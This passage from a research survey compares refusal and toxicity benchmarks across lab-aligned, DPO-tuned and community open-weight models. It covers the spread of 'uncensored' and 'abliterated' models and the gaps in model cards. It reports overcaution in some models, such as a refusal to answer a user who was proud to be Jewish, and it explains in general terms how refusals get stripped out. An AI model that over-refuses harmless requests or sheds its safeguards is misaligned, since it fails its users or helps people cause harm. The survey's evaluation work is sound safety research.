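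Cost does not explain the gap either. SFT of the 70B model took 648 GPU-hours, or about $1,300 at $2 per hour, and adding refusals to the data would not have raised that much. Nvidia's Nemotron, a fourth model built on Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 69.0. The four developers' results range from 57.9 to 88.3 despite the shared base model, which suggests that their training choices caused the differences.

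DPO alone cannot explain why community models and lab-aligned models differ in safety, because laboratories use it too. Shi and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 with DPO and an added SFT term. In the 70B comparison, Llama and Tülu 3 were therefore both trained partly with DPO, while the less safe Hermes 3 was not.

However, DPO at a large company does not guarantee safety training. Cisco used SFT and DPO to make Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity assistant also built on a Llama 3.1 base model. Neither that model nor its successor had dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction tuning, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li et al., 2026). Cisco recommends deploying the successor with a suitable system prompt and guardrails, which is close to Nous Research's position.

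### Olmo 3 at each stage

For Olmo 3, Ai2 trained two kinds of assistant from the same base model. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the scores of the 7B versions, each the mean of three test runs. Ai2 used the first six tests during development and held back the last four. StrongReject consists largely of attacks, ToxiGen contains requests for toxic text about social groups, and BBQ tests for stereotypes. WMDP has questions about knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and its score is the share the model gets wrong.

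| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, final | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest, harmful | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest, harmless | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
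| WildGuardTest | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| XSTest | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| **Average, six development tests** | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| StrongReject | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| ToxiGen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| BBQ, accuracy | 74.3 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| WMDP | 47.2 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
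| **Average, all ten tests** | 85.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The averages count the two WildJailbreakTest rows as one test, following Ettinger and colleagues. On the six development tests, DPO raised the average by 0.5 points for Instruct and 1.8 for Think. For the 32B models, it lowered the average by 3.1 points for Instruct and raised it by 0.5 for Think. DPO was roughly neutral in three of the four cases.

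The 7B Instruct model's average safety score held steady after DPO, but its scores on individual tests changed greatly in both directions. It refused fewer of the harmful WildJailbreakTest prompts (72.5%, down from 80.9%) and resisted DoAnythingNow less well. But it refused more HarmBench requests, and its over-refusal of the harmless WildJailbreakTest prompts dropped from 11.9% to 3.6%. Many users would accept that tradeoff, though someone worried about deliberate misuse might not.

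DPO may have changed the Think model less than it changed Instruct because the team trained Think with a learning rate less than a tenth as high. Both runs used a length-normalised DPO loss and made one pass over the data, with 260,000 pairs for Instruct and 150,000 for Think.

The difference between Instruct and Think is much larger than any effect of DPO. They share a base model but were already 24 points apart on the development tests after SFT, which used 3.4 billion tokens for Instruct and 45.4 billion for Think. Reasoning before answering may also make refusal less likely, but this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the data.

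By the same calculation, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B averages 73.4 on the development tests, and Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning switched off, averages 78.4. Both score lower than Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2's previous model, Olmo 2 7B, averages 91.1, which is higher than its successor's score.

A model that refuses almost everything can also get a high average score. K2-V2 70B, from the open-model project LLM360, refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreakTest prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still averaged 88.5 on the six tests, just below the 89.5 of Ai2's finished 32B Instruct model, which answered 98.8% of the same harmless prompts.

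### An outside test of Olmo 3 and commercial models

In November 2026, researchers at the IT services company Cognizant published *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial and open-weight models on the same requests. It used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and up to 440 from *SORRY-Bench*. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each final answer safe or unsafe. The last column shows the share of answers that *SORRY-Bench*'s own judge model classified as fulfilling the request. All figures are percentages, and lower is safer.

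| Model | AILuminate: unsafe | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | SORRY-Bench: fulfilled, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.8 | 5.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 | 12.3 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8 | 19.3 | – |
| VibeThinker 3B | 18.3 | 14.5 | 38.5 |
| VibeThinker 1.5B | 54.5 | 53.6 | 83.0 |
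| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 55.2 | 58.2 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 35.4 | 39.0 | 55.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | 4.8 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 8.9 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, final | 9.8 | 3.9 | 24.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT | 13.8 | 8.9 | 34.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO | 18.2 | 12.2 | 46.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, final | 15.3 | 7.6 | 34.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, five versions | 13.9–59.3 | 10.3–55.7 | 18.1–89.0 |

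The three commercial models gave unsafe answers to 2.5–4.3% of AILuminate prompts, while the small open-weight models from other developers did so for 10.8–55.2%. This comparison does not fairly measure the effect of openness, because the commercial models are much larger and their providers also filter requests. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or the provider blocked the request, on about 18% of prompts, and the audit counted these as safe. Among the answers the judge scored, GPT-5.5's unsafe rate was 3.0%, so the ranking hardly changes.

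Missing answers matter more for VibeThinker 3B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo. It gave no final answer to more than a third of the AILuminate prompts, and its unsafe-response rate of 18.3% covers only the rest. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but the model failed to finish reasoning on those prompts rather than refusing them.

After SFT, the small open-weight model Olmo 3 7B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of AILuminate prompts, close to Claude Sonnet 5's rate, and to 3.0% of *SORRY-Bench* prompts, slightly fewer than any of the commercial models. Excessive caution may explain some of these low rates. The audit included no harmless prompts, but on Ai2's tests the SFT version refused more harmless WildJailbreakTest prompts than the later versions did.

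DPO raised the unsafe-response rate in both Olmo branches. Instruct gave about 50 more unsafe answers out of 1,200 on AILuminate, too many to attribute to chance. It gave only about ten more on SORRY-Bench, but the unsafe rate also rose under SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 14.2% to 24.9%. Reinforcement learning then undid the increase for Think on SORRY-Bench, but the finished Instruct model was less safe than the SFT version on both sets of prompts.

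These findings differ from Ai2's, in which DPO improved both models' *HarmBench* scores. One possible reason is that AILuminate and *SORRY-Bench* include requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. A model that DPO has made more helpful might answer more of these requests while still refusing to help with crimes. Latif and colleagues did not compare results by topic across the stages, so this explanation is a guess.

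Ai2 made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without any safety training. The version trained on a general mixture of tasks gave unsafe answers to 59.3% of AILuminate prompts, compared with 35.4% for the base model, perhaps because training had made it better at answering. The version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to only 13.9%.

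### Differences among laboratories

"As safe as a lab-aligned model" can mean different things. In May 2026, Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 open-weight assistants, most of them from companies and research institutes. The table shows some of its results on OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 toxic ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Toxic prompts answered harmfully (%) |
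|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 13.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.13 | 15.69 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

A community model that answered 10% of toxic prompts harmfully would compare badly with Llama 3 but well with Mistral's own assistant. Frequent refusal does not guarantee safety. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Across all the models, the correlation between these two rates was −0.03, practically zero.

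Alibaba's version of Qwen 2.5 32B gave no harmful answers to the toxic prompts, while DeepSeek's 32B model gave harmful answers to almost 16% of them. DeepSeek built its model on Qwen 2.5 32B, so the difference comes from later training.

Hasan and Biswas conclude that behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families. Their evidence comes mainly from ToxiGen. The OR-Bench results fit this conclusion less well, with over-refusal rates of 10.4% in Llama 2 7B, 11.1% in Llama 3 8B, 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B. Comparisons between a community model and Llama therefore need to specify the Llama model.

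The harm also varied by group. On ToxiGen, Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts about people with mental disabilities and 2.6% of prompts about Asian people. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused to reply to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

### When judge models disagree

Many of these rankings depend on which model grades the answers. In the Cognizant audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated all three commercial models safer on *SORRY-Bench* than Qwen2.5 1.5B. *SORRY-Bench*'s own judge reversed the order, scoring the Qwen model as fulfilling 13.1% of requests and the commercial models 17.0–23.2%. That judge scores whether a model fulfils the request, which may be acceptable on topics such as legal advice, and a more capable model can fulfil more requests. Both judges rated VibeThinker 1.5B far less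 safe than the commercial models, so large differences are more trustworthy than small ones.

Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on the same answers. The over-refusal rates they measured had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful-answer rates only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the Llama judge rated answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts as harmful, and the Qwen judge 1.12%. The judges differed mainly over answers with disclaimers or indirect help. Refusals are easy to recognise, but the two judges apply different thresholds when deciding whether such answers are harmful.

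It is unclear which judge was more accurate. One of the researchers read 50 *XSTest* answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers cannot both be right, because the judges' labels conflicted on every answer and the two counts should therefore total no more than 50. The paper's appendix also reports that the judges agreed on every *XSTest* answer, which contradicts the existence of these 50 disagreements.

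Both judges were also tested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from the same company as two of the three commercial models it graded. It gave the lowest unsafe rates to GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, so its scores show no obvious bias towards its own company's models. Still, two models may be equally safe even if different judges score them at 5% and 10%.

### Developers who grade their own models

Ai2 chose and ran the tests for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and built the WildGuard classifier that graded most of the answers. Two of the tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, have companion training sets, and the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think included about 38,000 examples from WildGuard and 41,000 from WildJailbreak. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, but a model can still learn the style of a test's prompts without seeing the exact ones.

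Leaving out those two companion tests reverses one of the Tülu 3 comparisons. The finished 8B model still beats Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, by 83.9 to 74.8. The 70B model leads Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B by 1.3 points across all six tests but trails it by 86.2 to 90.8 on the remaining four.

Held-out tests are a better safeguard. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues reserved unseen tests for every skill except safety. Ettinger and colleagues added four held-out safety tests for Olmo 3, but these vary in value. Nearly every model scores about 100 on ToxiGen, and models that know less score better on WMDP. StrongReject is the most informative about refusals. The final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model leads Qwen 3 8B by 4.6 points and Qwen 2.5 7B by 9.9 on StrongReject, compared with 9.2 and 14.2 on the development tests. The scales differ, but some of Ai2's lead may come from using the development tests to guide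 training.

Other laboratories could have the same advantage without anyone knowing. Lambert and colleagues say they cannot rule out that closed models were trained on the tests, and most companies do not publish their fine-tuning data. Ai2 does, so readers can at least find the overlap.

Ettinger and colleagues write that "we're incentivized to maximize the benchmark" when discussing AlpacaEval, the chat test on which Zephyr did well, even though they dislike the style of the answers it rewards. As with Zephyr, the pressure to score well can discourage refusals.

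Published scores also come mainly from developers who have worked on safety. Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 3 on 17 benchmarks, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests, and the Zephyr team left safety evaluation for later. This report has safety scores for Hermes 3 only because a competing laboratory tested it. Averaging developers' published scores would therefore probably make community models look safer than they are.

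## Audits of community models on Hugging Face

Researchers who download and test community models find that many behave much like the models they were built from, and some are clearly less safe. Models released to refuse less usually refuse less. These audits contain little direct evidence about preference tuning, because only two of the community models tested have a preference-tuning method in their names, although others may also have been preference-tuned.

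### An early audit of toxicity

In 2024, Hawkins and colleagues tested 28 models with at most eight billion parameters: four base models, six lab-aligned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, six versions they tuned themselves, and 12 community models. Each model received 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample of *RealToxicityPrompts*, another 1,000 came from the most toxic part of the same set, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. The team cut every answer at 50 tokens, so they would have missed answers that became abusive after that point.

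The researchers made their own versions by training each lab-aligned model with LoRA for one pass over Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions that Fraser and colleagues later used. The table shows the percentage of answers that the classifier rated toxic. Microsoft has not released base versions of the Phi models.

| Model | Base | Lab-aligned | Lab-aligned, then Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
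| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The laboratories' training had lowered toxicity in all four model families with a base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly reversed most of that reduction in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and left Gemma 2B more toxic than its base model. Llama 2, which started with the highest toxicity rate of the six lab-aligned models, was the only one that did not become more toxic.

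Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or picked up the style of the new data. If they were forgetting, each should drift back towards the toxicity of its own base model. If they were picking up the new style, they should all end up at a similar rate. The second explanation fits the results somewhat better. The six models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards, and Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its base model, which forgetting alone would not explain. But six models are too few to settle the question. The names of five of the tuned models also suggest that the team trained 4-bit copies, so quantisation may account for part of the change.

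Fraser et al. and Cao et al. later measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity. They found that compliance often rose after SFT on harmless data, so the Dolly result was not specific to one classifier.

### Twelve popular community models

To choose the community models, Hawkins and colleagues sorted the versions of each lab-aligned model by monthly downloads, removed the quantised copies and took two per model. Together the 12 had about 64,000 downloads in the month before the audit. A Chinese-language version of Llama 3.1 accounted for 41,263 of these, while one version of Phi-3 had only 16, so not all of the 12 were popular.

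| Lab-aligned parent | Parent: toxic answers (%) | Community version | Community version: toxic answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.3 | Uncensored | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.3 | Guanaco | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | German | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | Chinese | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.1 | Customer support | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.1 | SFT on Orca answers | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.6 | Uncensored | 0.8 |
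| Gemma 2 2B | 0.6 | EZO Common | 0.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.5 | ORPO | 10.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.5 | Alpaca-style classification | 3.9 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.9 | Italian | 4.8 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.9 | Japanese | 3.6 |

Seven of the 12 stayed within one percentage point of their parents. But models with similar overall rates can still differ on particular prompts. The German and Chinese versions of Llama 3.1 did not differ credibly from their parent across all 2,400 prompts. On the most toxic prompts, the parent scored 7.2%, the German version 5.7% and the Chinese version 10.2%, and the team considered both differences from the parent credible.

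The largest increase in toxic answers came from the ORPO version of Phi-3, the only one of the 12 models with a preference-tuning method in its name. It gave about 240 toxic answers, compared with 84 from its parent, a difference far too large to be chance. Comparing chosen and rejected answers may not have caused the increase, because ORPO's loss also includes an SFT term, and SFT on Dolly had already raised the same Phi-3 model's rate of toxic answers to 6.6%.

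The name of the Gemma 2B version that reached 6.7% suggests that its developer ran SFT on the chosen answers from an Orca-style preference dataset. If so, the second-largest increase came from SFT on preference data rather than from preference tuning. The model would then belong in a survey of models trained on preference datasets, but not in one limited to models trained with DPO or a variant.

The two uncensored models gave very different results. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have used different datasets. The choice of prompts could also explain the difference. An audit of refusals needs harmful requests, but most of these prompts are unfinished sentences with nothing to refuse, so a model could lose all its refusals and still complete them much as before.

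### A later audit with harmful requests

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) mainly proposes a way to repair community models, but it also includes an audit of them. Before repairing the models, Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, compared them with the lab-aligned versions from the same families on 15 public test sets.

Their safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely, averaged over five test sets that include HarmBench and AdvBench. A second score measures how often the model accepts harmless requests, and a third measures knowledge and reasoning. The table shows each small model's scores minus those of the lab-aligned version, so negative numbers are worse in every column.

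| Model | Safety | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct** | | | |
| Meta's base model | −17.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Assistant trained on safety data with SFT and DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Function calling, version 2 | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Code | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Cyber threat assessment | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Uncensored | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
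| Function calling, earlier version | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Compared with Qwen3 1.7B** | | | |
| Code | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| SFT on harmful examples | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Guardrail model | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama models, but that average includes Meta's base model, which is not a community model. The seven community models lost an average of 3.1 points, or about 1.3 without the assistant trained on safety data.

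The only model in the audit whose name mentions DPO scored 14.2 points below Meta's assistant, even though its developer used a content-safety dataset from Nvidia. Its low score looks like strong evidence against preference tuning. The uncensored model lost only 1.9 points.

But the comparison probably uses the wrong starting model. Han and Takahashi also compared one middle-layer matrix in each model with the same matrix in Meta's assistant. For most community models, the difference was between 0.9% and 3.8% of the matrix's size. For the DPO model it was 18.3%, exactly the same as for Meta's base model. The developer therefore almost certainly started from the base model, which had none of the assistant's safety training to lose.

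The DPO model scored 3.3 points higher than the base model on safety and 4.3 points lower on accepting harmless requests. Its developer seems to have taught it to refuse slightly more. Like Anna's model in the earlier invented example, it scored far below the laboratory's version on safety but was no less safe than its base model.

Starting from a base model does not always lead to a low safety score. The Llama coding model was also 18.3% away from Meta's assistant, but scored only 3.1 points lower. It may have learned to refuse, or it may have answered harmful requests with irrelevant code, which would also count as safe.

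Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fairer but may conceal some of the damage, because a person running the model at home doesn't have to use one. The labels are also unreliable. Three judge models voted on each answer, and in a check on the repaired models all three agreed only 22% of the time. Differences of two or three points in the table are therefore too small to rely on. The low safety scores of the DPO model and the Qwen coding model are harder to dismiss, because each is more than 13 points below the lab-aligned version.

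The audit covers more kinds of model than Hawkins and colleagues' study did, but it is not a random sample. Han and Takahashi chose models with informative descriptions and deliberately included some whose developers had made them less safe.

### Models released to refuse less

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the largest study of uncensored models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated", a common label for models altered to stop them refusing requests. After removing image generators and other unrelated models, he had 8,608 repositories (model pages) from 1,303 accounts. These made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site when the search ended on 9 September 2025.

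The search terms include "roleplay", so the collection may contain storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests. It also leaves out any uncensored model whose uploader used none of the terms.

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models. A program picked candidates that appeared to have been modified and could run on a personal computer, favouring large and recent ones within each family. As a result, the smallest of the 20 had 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in the collection was about eight billion. Popularity was not a criterion. He also tested five unmodified models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral for comparison.

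The test consisted of 50 prompts, which DeepSeek's R1 drafted and Sokhansanj revised. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting partial as well as full compliance. On a sample of 300 answers, its decisions about whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. The decisions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the judges in Hasan and Biswas's audit, matched his only 68.3% of the time.

On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, rose from practically zero to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests involving prejudice. Size made no consistent difference among the modified models.

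The 61-point gap is too large to be an accident of which models were selected, but its exact size means little. Only four of the 20 modified models appear to have their direct parent among the five unmodified ones, so the study mostly compares models from different families. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests. Without it, the average for unmodified models would be about 14%.

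The prompts also reflect a broader definition of "unsafe" than usual. Sokhansanj wanted to cover Chinese and European regulations, so the set includes a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which many people would want a model to write. The results for harmful instructions are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

These figures describe what happens when developers set out to remove refusals. Sokhansanj selected all 20 modified models because they seemed to have been altered for that purpose, and 18 of them have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Developers can remove refusals without preference pairs, and a developer who uses DPO to improve a model's German has a different aim. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often ordinary preference tuning weakens refusals.

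### Downloads and numbers

The 8,608 repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Someone who downloads the same model onto three computers may be counted three times in Hugging Face's figures.

The top five accounts supply 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten supply 76.8% and the top 20 supply 85.8%. (In the paper's abstract, the 60.6% is for the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but in the results it is for the top five.) The most active account hosts 1,593 of the repositories. Some of the largest accounts mainly convert other people's models for use on personal computers, so the person distributing a model is often not the one who removed its safeguards.

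The number of uncensored models has grown since then, though no two counts use the same method:

- In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.
- For July 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 with that label or one of two similar ones.
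- In September 2026, the French web developer Julien Guézennec found 8,159 with the word "abliterated", according to Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*.

Sokhansanj's total of 8,608 is not directly comparable, because he used many more search terms. The rise from about 600 to over 8,000 for a single label is clear evidence of growth, but some of the rise may reflect uploaders switching from the label "uncensored" to "abliterated". All these counts can also include several copies of one model. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers, and many of those were conversions of models that someone had already uploaded.

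### The dispute over uncensored models

Eric Hartford, who made several early uncensored models, argued in a 2023 essay that safety training gets in the way of legitimate fiction and research, that people from different cultures and political groups should be able to have models that suit them, and that the owner of a computer should decide what the software on it does. He also argued that developers who want to add their own rules need to start from an assistant without anyone else's. Dineen and colleagues later used an uncensored Llama model as a similar starting point to test methods of teaching refusal.

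In the audit by Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3 8B's results give some support to the complaint about over-refusal, but Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both the harmless and the toxic prompts. Users tired of needless refusals can often switch to another lab-aligned model, without needing a model that will also explain how to commit fraud.

Switching may not help a novelist who wants a convincing murderer, or a security researcher who needs examples of malicious code. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, said police might use them to simulate attacks. Both men also worry about the models. Hunter described some that respond to a bomb plot with cheerful encouragement, which he thinks could push an isolated person further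 towards violence.

Hunter's observation is a reply to Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines and considers criminal use unavoidable because they are tools. A search engine may return the same dangerous information, but without the praise for the user's plan that a model can add.

Weidmann also objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Sokhansanj, who is much more concerned about the risks, accepts part of this. He suggests that more flexible safety training, adapted to the values of different communities or individuals, might mean fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored model.

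Critics are most concerned about easy access. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that people could modify all of them to bypass their safeguards. Deleting the finished models from Hugging Face would therefore make misuse less convenient but not impossible. The Waterloo researchers still defend open-weight models as essential for research and accountability.

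The risk from losing safeguards also depends on what the original model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, in September 2026. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. Losing the same safeguards would matter far less in a one-billion-parameter model that can barely write a program.

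Neither critics nor defenders of uncensored models can show how people mostly use them, because the models run on private computers and send no records to anyone. The evidence of misuse is anecdotal, and the evidence of legitimate use is no better. On misuse, NPR describes a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an uncensored model about explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool for scam calls.

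Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is debatable whether they also prohibit a model that merely answers everything. In October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but similar models from the same account stayed online. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research provided the scientific basis for one method of removing refusals, told him he feels "a bit torn" about the issue.

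### What model cards leave out

Users can tell from its name that a model is uncensored. For other community models, they have to rely on the model card, and most cards contain little safety information. Hawkins and colleagues audited 12 community models, none of which came with published safety results.

Han and Takahashi checked documentation on a larger scale. They collected 2,688 community versions of four small models, searched their model cards for words related to fine-tuning and safety, and had a judge model read the cards that matched. They did the same for 3,353 versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

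| The card states | Four small models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 1,060 (39%) | 2,085 (62%) |
| Training dataset | 362 (13%) | 815 (24%) |
| Anything about safety aims or measures | 147 (5%) | 324 (10%) |
| All of these and the task | 65 (2%) | 213 (6%) |

The percentages are shares of all the models collected. The judge may have misread some cards, and the keyword search may have missed others. The safety row also overstates how well developers document safety, because it counts a statement that the developer removed the model's refusals as safety documentation. Very few cards probably contain test results.

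Studies of better-known models find higher rates of safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75% of the cards had some safety-specific content. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 65% of 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. The most-downloaded models include many from large companies, which have staff to write documentation. Mentioning safety also takes much less work than testing it. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that about 74% of 500 manually reviewed cards contained no information about evaluation of any kind.

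These gaps limit what an auditor can conclude from a low score. The ORPO version of Phi-3 is named for its tuning method, but the auditors did not know exactly what data it was tuned on. If the chosen answers contained abuse, almost any method could have made the model more toxic, whereas polite answers would make the result much stronger evidence of a problem with ORPO. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need a second model trained on the same data by another method, which community developers rarely publish.

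A developer's intent is just as hard to establish. One who deletes refusals from a dataset to improve chat scores, as the Zephyr team may partly have done, can end up with a model that behaves like one made to be uncensored. The model card may mention neither decision. Even a stated aim can be a poor guide to a model's safety, since the uncensored Llama 3.2 1B in Han and Takahashi's audit scored higher on safety than the assistant trained on safety data.

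Auditors can sometimes identify the starting model without the developer's help. Measuring the distance between two models' parameters revealed one assistant's probable starting model, and anyone with both sets of parameters can repeat the measurement, but they cannot use it to reconstruct the training data. A developer could supply most of the missing information in a few lines by naming the exact starting model, the dataset and any filters, and by reporting results from the same refusal test before and after training.
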